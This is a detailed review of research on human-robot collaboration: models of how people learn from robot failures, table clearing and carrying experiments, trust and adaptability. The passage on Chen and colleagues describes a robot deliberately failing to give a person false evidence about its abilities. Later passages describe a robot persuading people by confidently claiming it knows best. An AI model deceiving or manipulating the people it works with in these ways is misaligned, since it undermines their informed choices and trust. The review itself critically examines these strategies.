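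Planning takes one comparison per robot action in each round, so the work for a task with m actions and T rounds is proportional to m × T, written O(mT). For twenty actions and a hundred rounds, that is 2,000 comparisons. A planner that considered every combination of learned and unlearned rows would have to handle over a million states. The paper's only theorem is that the robot can compute an optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work does not grow exponentially with the number of actions or rounds.

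The printed version of the algorithm has an error that gives a learned row credit for one round too few. Implemented as printed and run for three rounds with α = 0.9, the algorithm would keep the robot idle throughout. The robot in the experiment went for both bottles in the first round, so the error is probably only in the printed version. The idle row must also keep its "not learned" label, because otherwise the rule of playing the best row she already knows would leave the robot idle from the start.

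The lemmas assume that every row has the same learning probability, α. The paper does not prove the conjecture that they also hold when α differs between rows, and Nikolaidis's thesis, finished nine months later, still leaves this as future work. Half of the argument still holds, because the choice between staying with a known row and teaching a new one involves no α except the new row's. The half about which row to teach first does not carry over directly, because the chances of the person learning nothing now differ between rows and no longer cancel. The conjecture is probably still true. If the robot teaches the higher-reward row first and she does not learn it, the robot can still use the other row, so teaching the other row first gains little.

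Which row the robot should teach can depend on how likely the person is to learn each one, even if the lemmas hold. Suppose she would always understand why the bin fell but might not understand why the motors cut out. With three rounds left, going for the closest bottle would be worth 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Going for both would be worth more only if she had a better than 75 per cent chance of understanding why the motors cut out.

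### When the robot cannot tell whether she has learned

Suppose the robot can find out whether she has learned only by playing the row again. With three rounds left and α = 0.9, it goes for both bottles every time and expects 0, then 3.6, then 3.96 points. The total is 7.56, slightly less than the 7.6 it would expect if it could tell right away whether she had learned. The difference comes from the one person in ten who learns nothing from the first failure. With her, a robot that could tell would stay idle for the last two rounds and earn 4 points. A robot that can't tell fails a second time and then has a 0.9 chance of earning 4, for an expected 3.6.

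Finding out whether she has learned is more valuable to the robot when she is less likely to learn. With three rounds left and a learning probability of α = 0.6, going for both bottles is worth 6.4 to a robot that can find out and 5.76 to one that can't. Staying idle is worth 6 to either, so only the robot that can find out should teach her. Teaching becomes better than staying idle when α exceeds 0.5 for that robot, and about 0.63 for the other.

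A robot that doesn't know whether the person has learned also can't use the short calculation, because Nikolaidis and colleagues prove the lemmas only for a robot that does know. For any other robot, they plan over every combination of the three labels. They don't show that a faster method is impossible, and the slower method makes no practical difference in table clearing, which has only three actions.

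### Actions that draw out the person's goal

When the robot goes for both bottles a second time, it gives her another chance to learn and finds out whether she has learned already. Some actions only give the robot information about the person. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that helps a person cook without knowing which of thirty meals she is making. The two take turns, and many of the meals begin with the same steps, so a robot that only watches her may stay uncertain for a long time.

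Their robot tries to bring about what they call critical decision points, situations in which different goals call for different next actions. It has a set of plausible ways to prepare each meal, and from these it works out how likely each next action would be if she were making that meal. It then adds up how much these probabilities differ between each pair of meals. If the total is high, her next move will reveal a lot about which meal she is making. If every meal calls for the same next step, the total is zero and the robot will learn nothing from watching her.

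Suppose a robot is helping a person who might be making a salad or a stew, which share most of their ingredients. The robot fetches the missing ingredients instead of putting anything in the pan or the bowl. She then has to put the kale in the pan for stew or in the bowl for salad, so the robot can tell which dish she is making.

To choose an action, the robot considers possible futures up to four moves ahead and gives each one two scores. One measures whether its own actions would be useful for many different meals, and so unlikely to be wasted if its guess is wrong. The other measures how much it would learn about her goal. The two aims support each other because when the robot does the jobs that many recipes share, it leaves her the jobs that identify the meal.

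In simulation, a meal took 18.7 steps on average if the pair wasted none. They needed 0.70 extra steps with this method and 11.0 with Bayesian Delegation, where the robot infers the goal from her actions but does not steer her towards a revealing choice. With an earlier version of the method of Ghose and colleagues, which ignored what the pair had already done, they needed 9.46 extra steps.

By comparison, a robot that chose its actions mainly for the information they would bring needed 7.02 extra steps. Ghose and colleagues think it committed too early to actions that suited only a few meals. In a trial on a physical robot, for example, it fetched an onion when the person was making a smoothie. Like the table-clearing robot, it should have weighed the benefit of the information against the drawbacks of getting it.

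The simulated cooks always followed a recipe that the robot knew, and they made no mistakes. In the trials on a physical robot, one of the researchers acted as the partner and prepared two meals. The new method took one extra step for one meal and three for the other, while the other methods took between seven and ten. These trials show that the method can run on a real robot, but they don't show how other people would respond. The method also assumes that the person doesn't change her mind about what to cook.

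The robot can use the same idea against someone who doesn't want to be understood. Ghose and colleagues also had a robot play hide-and-seek with a second robot steered by a researcher. The seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider flee, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went at a critical decision point. It caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that explored at random needed 39 more steps, and one that just tried to get close needed 24 more.

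The table-clearing robot needs the person to learn something, so there is always a chance of 1 − α that its lesson will be wasted. The cooking robot only needs to see the person's next move. Her beliefs about the robot need not change, and she may not notice that it has steered her. But if she already has a wrong idea of what the robot can lift, the robot won't correct it by finding out that she wants a stew.

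### What a deliberate failure costs

In table clearing, the robot fails at something it can't do without a person's help. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a stranger case, in which a robot fails on purpose at an easy task to warn the person about a hard one. The robot clears bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or takes the object herself. The payoffs are as follows.

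| Outcome | Plastic bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by these payoffs alone, she should let the robot take the glass only if she thinks it has more than a 75 per cent chance of succeeding. Suppose the robot is likely to drop the glass, but she trusts it too much to step in. The robot cannot speak to warn her. According to the strategy that Chen and colleagues compute, it should deliberately fail with the bottles to lower her trust, so that she steps in when it reaches for the glass. Each deliberate failure gives up 1 point, while a broken glass would lose 9.

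The strategy works because Chen and colleagues represent her trust as a single number that applies to every object. In the best-response model, a dropped bottle would teach her nothing about glasses, so the robot would have to break a glass to teach her about them. How much damage the robot must do to teach her about its abilities therefore depends a great deal on whether she generalises from one object to another.

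With the same payoffs, a good action for teaching her may be a poor one for finding out what she thinks. If the robot fails with a bottle, the score is no lower than if she had stepped in, so even a person with very little trust has no reason to interfere. The robot therefore learns almost nothing about how much she trusts it when she lets it take the bottle. Reaching for the glass would be a much better test, but it could lose 9 points.

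Chen and colleagues tested their general approach with 201 people online and 20 people working with a real robot, but in those experiments the robot always succeeded and used the bottles to build trust. They worked out the strategy of failing on purpose from a model of trust, which they fitted to data from another online session in which the robot often failed.

This strategy is also less honest than the table-clearing robot's stall over the far bottle, which shows her something true about its motors. Here the robot drops a bottle that it could have lifted, giving her false evidence about its ability to lift bottles so that she will make the right decision about the glass. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect a robot that shares their aims to deceive them. That is reasonable for a first meeting, but someone who found out that the robot had been pretending might not take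 its next failure seriously.

Even a genuine failure may do harm that the payoff matrix leaves out. Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which early failures lowered people's trust far more than later ones. A robot that needs to lower a person's trust can use this effect, but it is a problem for the table-clearing robot, which should fail as early as possible according to the lemmas. A person who lost confidence after the first round might decide to carry the bottles herself. The best-response model excludes this reaction, because in the model a failure changes only what she knows about that row.

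Failures may also break things. If each one did extra damage worth d points, the condition for teaching would become

α(n − 1)(R_k − S) > S − C_k + d

With three rounds left and α = 0.9, going for both bottles would be worthwhile as long as d was below 1.6. With thirty rounds left, the robot would accept damage worth 50 points, the same value as clearing 50 objects off the table. A household robot may have thousands of rounds left, and the formula would then justify almost any damage to which its designers had assigned a number. The designers would need to limit deliberate damage or give the robot a less damaging way to teach.

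### Telling her instead

A robot that can talk could instead ask her to move the bin and empty the far bottle before the first round starts. If she does, the team can earn 12 points over three rounds, compared with an expected 7.6 when the robot starts with a failure. If she ignores the request, the robot can still fail on purpose as planned. In the model, then, the robot should always try an explanation first if giving it loses no points. Even a 10 per cent chance that she acts on it would add 0.44 points to the expected total.

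This objection is a problem for the version of the model with the short calculation, because there the robot has to find out after each round whether she has learned. The simplest way is to ask her. In the experiment, the experimenter did this for the robot by asking participants what they would do if it repeated its action. A robot that can ask such a question can usually also tell her the answer. Deliberate failure makes most sense for a robot that cannot speak, but the lemmas do not cover such a robot unless it can tell from her face whether she has learned.

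There are still reasons not to rely on speech. Ghose and colleagues point out that talking may interrupt another conversation or activity, that some people have disabilities that make it difficult, and that words leave out details, as when someone asks for oatmeal without saying whether she wants it made with milk or water. They are discussing what people tell robots, but the same applies to what robots tell people. A robot that says it cannot lift heavy things has not told its teammate which bottles are too heavy. She may also not believe the warning, or may forget it by the time it matters, whereas a robot that has just stalled in front of her is harder to ignore.

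Yet when the robot stalled in the table-clearing experiment, the experimenter told participants that it had failed and that, according to the error message, its motors had exceeded their torque limits. The experimenter also briefly explained how torque depends on distance and force. The learning probability in this task therefore applies to people who got both a failure and an explanation. No group got the explanation without the failure, so we can't tell how much the failure itself contributed. Nikolaidis later tested spoken commands, but on a different task.

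Robots can also show a limitation without failing. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) describe a way to generate movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it can't in *Expressing Robot Incapability*. Their method looks for the movement most similar to doing the task successfully, within the robot's physical limits. In a user study, people understood both the goal and the reason for the limitation from these movements, thought better of the robot, and were more willing to work with it again. This is encouraging because early failures can badly damage trust.

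A table-clearing robot might act out a failed lift of the far bottle before the first round. If this taught its human partner as well as a real failure does, the team could expect about 11.56 points over three rounds instead of 7.6, because the lesson would no longer use up a round. But she would have to work out that emptying the bottle would let the robot lift it, which is harder than seeing that the robot can't lift it now.

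## The table-clearing experiment

To test their model, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited 60 people on a university campus and had each clear the table three times with a real robot. Some worked with a robot that planned for partial adaptation, in which a person can learn only about the action she has just seen. Others worked with a robot that planned for complete adaptation, in which she can learn the whole payoff matrix from one action. The researchers predicted that teams with the first robot would score higher.

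They also varied whether the robot could detect what its partner had learned, which made four groups. Each participant worked with only one version of the robot, because anyone who had seen one version stall would have brought that knowledge to the next.

The experimenter explained the task, listed what the participant and the robot could each do, and asked participants to get as many objects as possible into the bins in every round. Participants knew from the start that they could empty bottles and move bins, but not that either would help. When the robot failed to lift the far bottle, the experimenter reported the motor error and briefly explained torque. After the last round, participants answered open-ended questions on video.

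In two of the groups, the experimenter asked people after each round how they would respond if the robot took the same action again, and entered "learned" or "not learned" into the program that chose the robot's next action. The question may itself have helped people learn by prompting them to think about what to change.

Both robots planned with a learning probability of α = 0.9. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose this value, rather than measuring it, because they expected most participants to work out the right response after seeing a failure.

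### What each robot did

When it could not tell what people had learned, the partial-adaptation robot went for both bottles in all three rounds. The complete-adaptation robot started with the closest bottle, because it assumed that either failure would teach people everything and this one lost fewer points. It knocked the blue bin off the table, scored 1, and then went for both bottles in rounds two and three.

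The next table gives the expected scores when the robot can't tell what people have learned. The last row shows the complete-adaptation robot's expected score if people actually learn about only one action at a time.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-adaptation robot | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Complete-adaptation robot, by its own forecast | 1 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 8.56 |
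| Complete-adaptation robot, if people adapt partially | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The complete-adaptation robot chose this plan because its forecast is one point higher than the other robot's. But if people adapt only partially, they first see the robot fail with the far bottle in round two. That round earns nothing, and the last round has an expected score of only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points, which brings the plan's expected total to 4.6. The partial-adaptation robot should therefore score 64 per cent more (7.56 / 4.6 = 1.64).

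### The results

Teams with the partial-adaptation robot scored more. Their mean total over the three rounds was 42 per cent higher when the robot could not detect what people had learned, and 52 per cent higher when it could.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the spread of scores within them. For the robot's assumption about adaptation, the result was F(1,56) = 18.58, p < 0.001. If the assumption made no difference, a value this large would occur in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. The effect is large for an experiment on people, since these figures imply that the assumption accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores, excluding any variation due to the other factor.

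The robot's ability to tell what people had learned had no significant effect, and there was no significant interaction, so the gap between 42 and 52 per cent may well be chance. For the partial-adaptation robot, the model predicts a difference of only 0.04 points, which is too small for an experiment with 60 people to detect.

### Where the predictions missed

The measured advantage was 42 per cent, well short of the predicted 64. A lower α would not explain the shortfall. Only 73 per cent of the partial-adaptation robot's partners emptied the far bottle in round two, compared with the 90 per cent the model predicted. But setting α to 0.73 lowers the predicted totals to about 6.6 and 3.9, which raises the predicted advantage to 69 per cent.

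A better explanation is that some people emptied the bottle before they had any reason to. Three of the partial-adaptation robot's eleven partners did so in the first round, saying they had time. The model assumes that nobody will. With the other robot, four of ten emptied the bottle in round two, before they had seen it cause trouble, and two of the four also said they had time.

These people were acting rationally, even by the model's standards. If an extra chore is no trouble, someone who trusts the robot to lift both bottles has no reason to prefer clearing only the cups.

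We can roughly reconstruct the scores from these counts. Suppose that everyone who emptied the bottle also moved the bin and earned 4 points. The partial-adaptation robot's teams would then have averaged 1.1 points in round one and 2.9 in round two. All of them had learned by round three, which adds another 4 points for a total of 8.0. They scored 42 per cent more than the complete-adaptation robot's teams, whose total would therefore have been about 5.6. Both robots seem to have done better than the model predicted, and the complete-adaptation robot gained more from people's unprompted help.

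The 73 per cent seems to overstate how much people learned from a failure. The three who emptied the bottle in round one never saw the robot stall, so they had no failure to learn from. If they did the same in round two, they were three of the eight people who got it right. The other five were among the eight people who had watched the robot fail, a success rate of 63 per cent. If α were 0.9, five or fewer of those eight would get it right only about 4 per cent of the time, so α was probably lower, though eight people are too few to say by how much.

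The error was much larger for the complete-adaptation robot. It forecast that 90 per cent of its partners would empty the far bottle in round two, but only 40 per cent did. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this to people not inferring from the fallen bin that the robot would be unable to lift the second bottle. In the other group, three people, or about 27 per cent, emptied the bottle early, without having seen anything fail. The groups are too small to distinguish 27 per cent from 40 per cent. This is the study's best evidence for partial adaptation, because people seem to have learned little or nothing about the second failure from watching the first.

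The model got the main pattern right, but it was wrong about how many people would help unprompted and probably about how fast the others would learn. Nikolaidis and his co-authors are therefore too generous when they claim, in a later summary of his work, that the model can accurately capture how people's behaviour changed in this task.

### How many people were in each group

The counts above come from groups of ten and eleven, but sixty people split evenly into four groups would give fifteen in each. Nikolaidis repeats both figures in his thesis without explanation. If they are the full sizes of the two groups in which the robot could not tell what people had learned, the other two groups had 39 people between them.

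The reported statistics don't show whether the groups were equal in size. The 56 in F(1,56) is the number of participants minus the number of groups, so the analysis included all 60 people, but it would be 56 however they were divided. The 73 per cent could be eight people out of eleven or eleven out of fifteen. Unequal groups would not invalidate the main result, but they would matter more for the finer comparisons, where one or two people can change the outcome.

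### Simulated people and longer tasks

An experiment with a single payoff matrix can't show how the two robots would compare on other tasks, so Nikolaidis and colleagues also ran simulations. For each number of rounds, they generated 1,000 random payoff matrices, with random values of α, and ran each robot's plan 100 times on every matrix. The robots could not detect what their simulated partners had learned.

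The two robots scored the same when there was only one round, since nobody had a chance to adapt. The partial-adaptation robot scored more per round over a wide range of longer tasks, but its lead shrank when there were many rounds.

The complete-adaptation robot starts with the wrong lesson, so it falls one round behind the partial-adaptation robot in teaching people about the far bottle. It scores 2.96 points fewer over three rounds, and almost exactly 3 fewer over any longer task. After that, both robots go for both bottles with people who know what to do, so the gap stops growing while their total scores keep rising. The partial-adaptation robot would be about 9 per cent ahead after ten rounds and less than 1 per cent after a hundred.

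So the choice of assumption matters a lot in a task as short as the experiment's three rounds. A robot that shared a kitchen with someone for a year would lose very little by assuming complete adaptation, as long as it kept trying after the first failure and no failure did lasting damage.

The simulated people all learned according to the partial-adaptation model. The simulations therefore show how much a robot loses by assuming complete adaptation if people adapt only partially, but they are not evidence that people do. A fairer test of robustness would have included some simulated people who learned everything at once, or who learned nothing from a first failure and a lot from a second.

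### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment compared two robots that both had a model of how people learn. It did not include a robot without one, which is a serious gap. When the partial-adaptation robot had no way to detect what people had learned, it went for both bottles in every round, whatever its partner did. A robot programmed to repeat the action with the highest number in the payoff matrix would have done the same. In that setting, the results show that planning with a better model of learning is better than planning with a bad one, but not that it is better than having no model.

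The two robots would have differed slightly when the robot could tell what people had learned, because the partial-adaptation robot stays idle after a failed lesson. The difference would have been larger in a shorter task, because with only two rounds the robot stays idle from the start under the model.

An idle robot would have been another useful comparison. It would have scored 6 over three rounds if people had cleared their cups each time. By the rough reconstruction above, the partial-adaptation robot scored about 8.0, though some of its lead over an idle robot came from people who emptied the bottle unprompted. If everyone had waited for a failure and then learned with a probability of 63 per cent, its expected total would have been about 5.9, roughly the same as an idle robot's. The complete-adaptation robot, at about 5.6, probably did worse than an idle one would have.

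The experiment also does not show that the best-response model predicts people better than the bounded-memory model, because the rival robot assumed complete adaptation. Nikolaidis and colleagues present that assumption as the basis of their earlier work on mutual adaptation. But the earlier work used the bounded-memory model, in which a person may switch to the plan the robot is following, and a person can do that without learning the payoffs of every other action. In the thesis, Nikolaidis no longer links the rival to earlier work and describes it only as a robot that models people as learning the best response to all its actions.

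The experiment also doesn't test whether people choose the best response to what they believe. That would require fitting several models to the participants' choices and comparing how well they predict them. The counts are evidence against one simple alternative, in which people know the true payoffs and make random errors at a constant rate. If that were true, the chance of emptying the bottle would stay the same from round to round, but the share of participants who emptied it rose from 27 per cent to 73 per cent and then to 100 per cent. But almost any model in which people learn from a failure would predict a rise like that.

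### The experimenter's explanation

Participants learned about the motors partly from the experimenter, who explained torque after a robot stalled. The partial-adaptation robot stalled in round one, so most of its partners heard the explanation with two rounds left to use it. The other robot could not stall until round two. Some of the measured advantage therefore comes from hearing the explanation a round earlier.

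Explanations can make a considerable difference, which varies with the type of failure. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had people and a robot fill a shelf together. When the robot failed, it explained the problem and how to resolve it, either by handing over the object or by leaving the person to finish the job. Some explanations covered only the failed action, and others added the cause or what the robot had done before. Whether people resolved the failure depended on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. A learning probability measured with one failure and one explanation may therefore be a poor estimate for other combinations.

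An explanation might also change what people generalise. Kwon and colleagues hope that people who understand why a robot can't do something will judge its abilities on other tasks more accurately. For example, someone who has been told that torque grows with weight and distance can infer that the robot will struggle with a full kettle at the far end of the counter. A better explanation makes her learning look less like partial adaptation. The table-clearing task could not test this, because the explanation concerned the far bottle and there was no second heavy object to apply it to.

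Different people would probably also need different values of α. Nikolaidis and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their participants came from a university campus, where most people could see what to do once they knew that the motors had exceeded their limits. They report no trust ratings, so we don't know what participants thought of a robot that began by failing.

### A shopping task with a similar robot

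The closest follow-up applies the idea to a new task and uses a different model of the person. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, had people collect the items on a shopping list with a robot that did not know what was on it. The robot could not pick up small sweets, and participants were not allowed to pick up a corrosive cleaning product. Each list had eight or nine items and each partner had only six turns, so neither could complete a list alone.

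Half the participants worked with a robot that tracked what each partner could do and what the person believed the robot could do. Its planning included an extra reward for bringing those beliefs closer to the truth. In the table-clearing model, by contrast, teaching is rewarded only through the points it brings in later rounds. This robot could also teach more gently, by hovering over the sweets to show that it couldn't pick them up. The comparison robot tried to infer the shopping list but had no model of anyone's abilities.

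Teams with the first robot scored significantly more over the last three of the five rounds (p = 0.002), although of those three, only round four showed a significant difference by itself. Their beliefs about what the robot could do also became more accurate. They reported more trust in the robot at the end, which is some evidence that a robot can reveal its limits without putting people off, at least when it doesn't break anything in the process.

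Lee and colleagues recruited only 28 people and excluded four who rated the robot as worse than themselves at picking up the cleaning product, even though they could not pick it up at all. The more successful robot also differed from the other in several ways. It learned what the person could do as well as teaching her what it could do, and either of these might have raised the score. An experiment that removed only the teaching would show how much it affected the score.

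## People who switch to the robot's plan

In table clearing, a person who sees the robot fail still has to work out how to respond. In some other jobs, the robot's movement shows her the whole plan, including her own part. If they are carrying a table together and the robot starts to turn it clockwise, she only has to turn it clockwise too, but she may not. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues proposed a model of how willing people are to go along with a robot in this way in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), a year before the best-response model.

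### Copying a plan

The bounded-memory model starts with a short list of plans for doing the job, each of which covers both partners' actions. At every step the person follows one of these plans and assumes the robot is following whichever plan it used most often over the last k steps. If that plan differs from hers, she switches to it at the next step with a probability called her adaptability. Adaptability ranges from 0, for a person who never switches, to 1, for a person who always switches after a single disagreement.

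The model gives her a short memory partly because people in a fast task have little time to think, and partly because the planner's computation grows exponentially with k. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1, which proved too short. In 23 per cent of cases, the person and the robot kept switching to each other's plan at the same time. When the person went back to her original plan, the robot had just been following that plan, so it counted her return as a concession and wrongly concluded that she was adaptable. With k set to 3, the robot could tell that she had gone back to her old plan.

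The bounded-memory person copies the robot's plan, while the best-response person works out her own reply. The bounded-memory person is as likely to switch to a worse plan as to a better one. Copying would not work for table clearing, where a robot reaching for a full bottle gives her nothing to copy. But the best-response model would do badly at table carrying, because it would predict that everyone gives way to the robot at once, and many people don't. If the robot pushes clockwise and the person pushes the other way, the table doesn't move, so her best reply is nearly always to push clockwise too.

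### When the robot should insist

The person and the robot can carry the table out of the room with the robot facing the door or facing the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward sensor can then detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way.

Suppose the team earns 20 points if the robot faces the door and 15 if it faces the room, the values that Nikolaidis and his co-authors used in a later study. Suppose also that each step in which the two push in opposite directions costs 1.5 points, and that they finish the job as soon as they push the same way. If the robot gives way at once, the team gets 15. If it insists, the first disagreement is certain, and she then gives way at each step with a probability equal to her adaptability. On average there are 1/adaptability disagreements, so insisting is worth

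20 − 1.5/adaptability

| Her adaptability | Average number of disagreements | Robot insists until she gives way | Robot gives way at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 18 | 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 18.5 | 15 |

The robot should insist if her adaptability is above 0.3, which is the penalty for one disagreement divided by the 5-point difference between the two goals. If the penalty were more than 5 points, the robot should give way even to someone who would switch after a single step. If there were no penalty, the robot should insist with anyone who might eventually switch.

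A planner can also penalise disagreement by discounting later rewards. With a discount of 10 per cent per step and no other penalty, the robot should insist on its plan when the person's adaptability is above one-third.

### How the robot estimates adaptability

The robot's planner can't observe a new partner's adaptability, so it treats it as a hidden state. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and treat them as equally likely at the start. The first disagreement reveals nothing about her adaptability, because she had not yet seen which way the robot would push. If she pushes her own way again at the next step, the probabilities change from 20 per cent each to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, and the average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If she instead gives way at the first opportunity, the percentages are reversed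 and the average rises to 0.75.

With the payoffs above, the robot does slightly better to begin by insisting, which earns about 15.3 points on average, compared with 15 for giving way. (This ignores the chance that she changes her mind in the same step as the robot.) If she refuses once, insisting once more is still slightly better than giving way, even though the estimate of 0.25 is below 0.3, because the disagreement that was certain to happen has already happened. If she refuses again, the robot should give way.

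Under the same policy, therefore, someone who is willing to switch ends up carrying the table the robot's way, while someone who isn't carries it her own way after a short struggle. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this mutual adaptation.

### Carrying a table online

To test the model, Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed data from 69 of them. Participants clicked buttons to choose which way to turn the table. If the robot had chosen the same direction, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise the table stayed still and they saw a message that the robot had tried to turn it the other way. The researchers nudged people towards the poorer goal by telling them the table was already turned slightly in that direction, and they excluded anyone who preferred the robot's goal from the start.

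One group worked with a robot that planned with the bounded-memory model, and another worked with a robot that had learned their preferences through cross-training. In the first group, 57 per cent of people ended up using the robot's plan, compared with 26 per cent in the second (p = 0.036). These figures are consistent with 13 of 23 people in the first group and 6 of 23 in the second. The result is fragile, because p would have been about 0.07 if one fewer person in the first group had switched.

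A third group had a robot that always insisted on its plan, and everyone followed it because there was no other way to finish. They rated their robot as less trustworthy than the first group rated theirs (p = 0.048), and some complained that it was stubborn, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. Trust in the bounded-memory robot was no worse than trust in the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. So a robot can apparently push for its own plan for a few steps without losing much trust, at least when people are clicking buttons for a few minutes.

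### Steering an arm with a joystick

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick, as someone with limited use of her arms might. Here she can't block the robot by pushing the other way, because only the robot's actions move the arm. Her goal is also harder to infer. If she pushes the joystick forward, she could be heading for either of two bottles, and she may overshoot. The robot therefore jointly estimates which bottle she wants and how adaptable she is. It can start by moving straight ahead and watching whether she keeps steering towards her bottle.

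In the experiment, 51 people each worked with a real robot arm to clear two bottles off a table, three times. They began by saying which bottle they wanted the robot to take first, and the researchers then made the other choice worth more, 11 points instead of 10. Of the 16 people whose robot used the model, 12 went along with its choice in at least one round and 9 did so in the last. Only 2 of 17 changed bottles when the robot followed their preference, so most of the switching was probably a response to the robot.

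Trust in the robot that used the model averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in a robot that always went for its own bottle (p = 0.010) but not significantly different from trust in one that followed people's preferences. The first comparison may not be quite fair. In his thesis, Nikolaidis says the researchers told two of the groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. He mentions no such warning for the group whose robot always went for its own bottle, so some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise.

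The robot's behaviour also depended heavily on the penalty for disagreement, which the researchers set at 0.32 points per step. In simulations, the robot always ignored the person when the penalty was smaller, and nearly always followed her when it was 0.45 or more. It treated adaptable and stubborn people differently only in the narrow range in between. The penalty is meant to represent the trust lost in a disagreement, but nobody had measured that trust in points. Nikolaidis suggests varying the penalty during the task, or including trust in the model directly.

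Neither bottle was really better. The researchers made the robot's goal whichever bottle the participant had not picked. The 12 people who switched showed that they would yield to a robot, which is what adaptability means in this model, but the experiment did not test whether people yield more readily when the robot is right.

### Asking and explaining

Pushing a table is a slow way to tell someone to turn it clockwise. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) let the robot either give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", or say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", which they intended as an explanation of its behaviour.

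In the model, each person also has a hidden compliance, the probability that she follows a command. This is separate from her adaptability because someone who resists a push may be happy to grant a request. The planner estimates both and chooses between pushing and speaking. The explanation doesn't tell her which way to turn, but the model assumes that it may change her adaptability. In preliminary data, people with an adaptability of at least 0.5 became fully adaptable after hearing it, while some of the least adaptable people did not change.

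The main experiment used the online table-carrying task with 151 people in three groups. Everyone whose robot could give commands switched to its plan, compared with 79 per cent of those whose robot could explain itself and 60 per cent of those whose robot was silent. The command group's rate was significantly higher than each of the others, but the explanation and silent groups did not differ significantly. Some people in the command and explanation groups switched after one disagreement and never heard the robot speak. If about 60 per cent would have switched with a silent robot, the commands seem to have led all the rest to switch.

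Trust ratings for the commanding and silent robots were equivalent to within half a point. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show this for the explaining robot, and they conclude that it did not retain people's trust. This conclusion is too strong, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower. But comments such as "he thinks that he knows better than me" do suggest that the explanation annoyed some participants.

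The researchers wondered whether the robot had sounded unsure of itself, so they ran a follow-up with 52 people in which it said "I know the best way of doing the task". This time 90 per cent switched, which was not significantly more than the earlier 79 per cent, and trust was about the same. They do not report a comparison with the silent robot's 60 per cent. If the original groups each had about fifty people, the gap between 60 and 90 per cent is very unlikely to be chance, though the groups did not take part at the same time. So a robot may persuade people to switch just by saying that it knows better, if it says so confidently enough.

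Neither sentence is really an explanation, since neither gives a reason. The robot could have said that it wouldn't be able to see the door if it faced the room. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest testing more informative sentences, and they cite research on self-driving cars in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving. A driver can see the obstacle, whereas the participants could not check whether the robot knew best. In the table-clearing experiment, people heard about torque just after the robot had stalled, so they had some evidence for what they were told. The speech experiment shows that a clear request works better than an unsupported claim, but it provides little evidence about how well a real explanation would work.

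Nikolaidis sees limits to having robots speak. Factories are often too noisy, and someone has to give the robot words for every action it might request. A robot that pushes instead needs only to recognise which plan the person is following.

### Whether adaptability lasts

In the original model, a person's adaptability stays the same throughout the task. If it were a stable trait, like patience, a household robot could estimate it once and use the estimate for other jobs. Nikolaidis ran two more online experiments relevant to whether adaptability is stable.

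In the first, 43 people carried the table four times. After the second time, the researchers reset the robot's estimate, so it pushed for its own plan again. The share of people who used the robot's plan rose from 47 per cent in the first half to 53 per cent in the second. Everyone who had switched to the robot's plan in the first half did so again in the second, but only 13 per cent of the others (about three people) switched.

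This pattern may reflect people repeating what has worked rather than a trait. Those who had switched to the robot's plan had finished the job that way. The others had finished it their own way after the robot switched to their plan, and they became more confident in their own ability. Nikolaidis had expected them to trust the robot more and therefore be more willing to follow it. Their trust did rise, but most of them still didn't follow it.

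People who started with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves were more likely to give way in the first half. These two ratings together explained about 36 per cent of the variation. Trust and self-confidence can both change with experience, which is one reason to doubt that adaptability is fixed.

In the second experiment, the person and the robot met in a hallway and had to pass on opposite sides. The researchers asked each person which side she preferred and then had the robot prefer the same one. Of the 65 people who did only this task, 48 per cent switched sides for the robot. Another 58 people carried the table first and then did the hallway task. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79 per cent also insisted in the hallway, while only 50 per cent of those who had adapted to the robot adapted again. The reported statistics fit counts of 19 out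 of 24 people and 17 out of 34, respectively.

People's behaviour with the table therefore predicted their behaviour in the hallway to a statistically significant degree (p = 0.028), but only weakly, explaining about 12 per cent of the variation. A robot that expected people who adapted in the first task to adapt again in the second would have been wrong about half of them.

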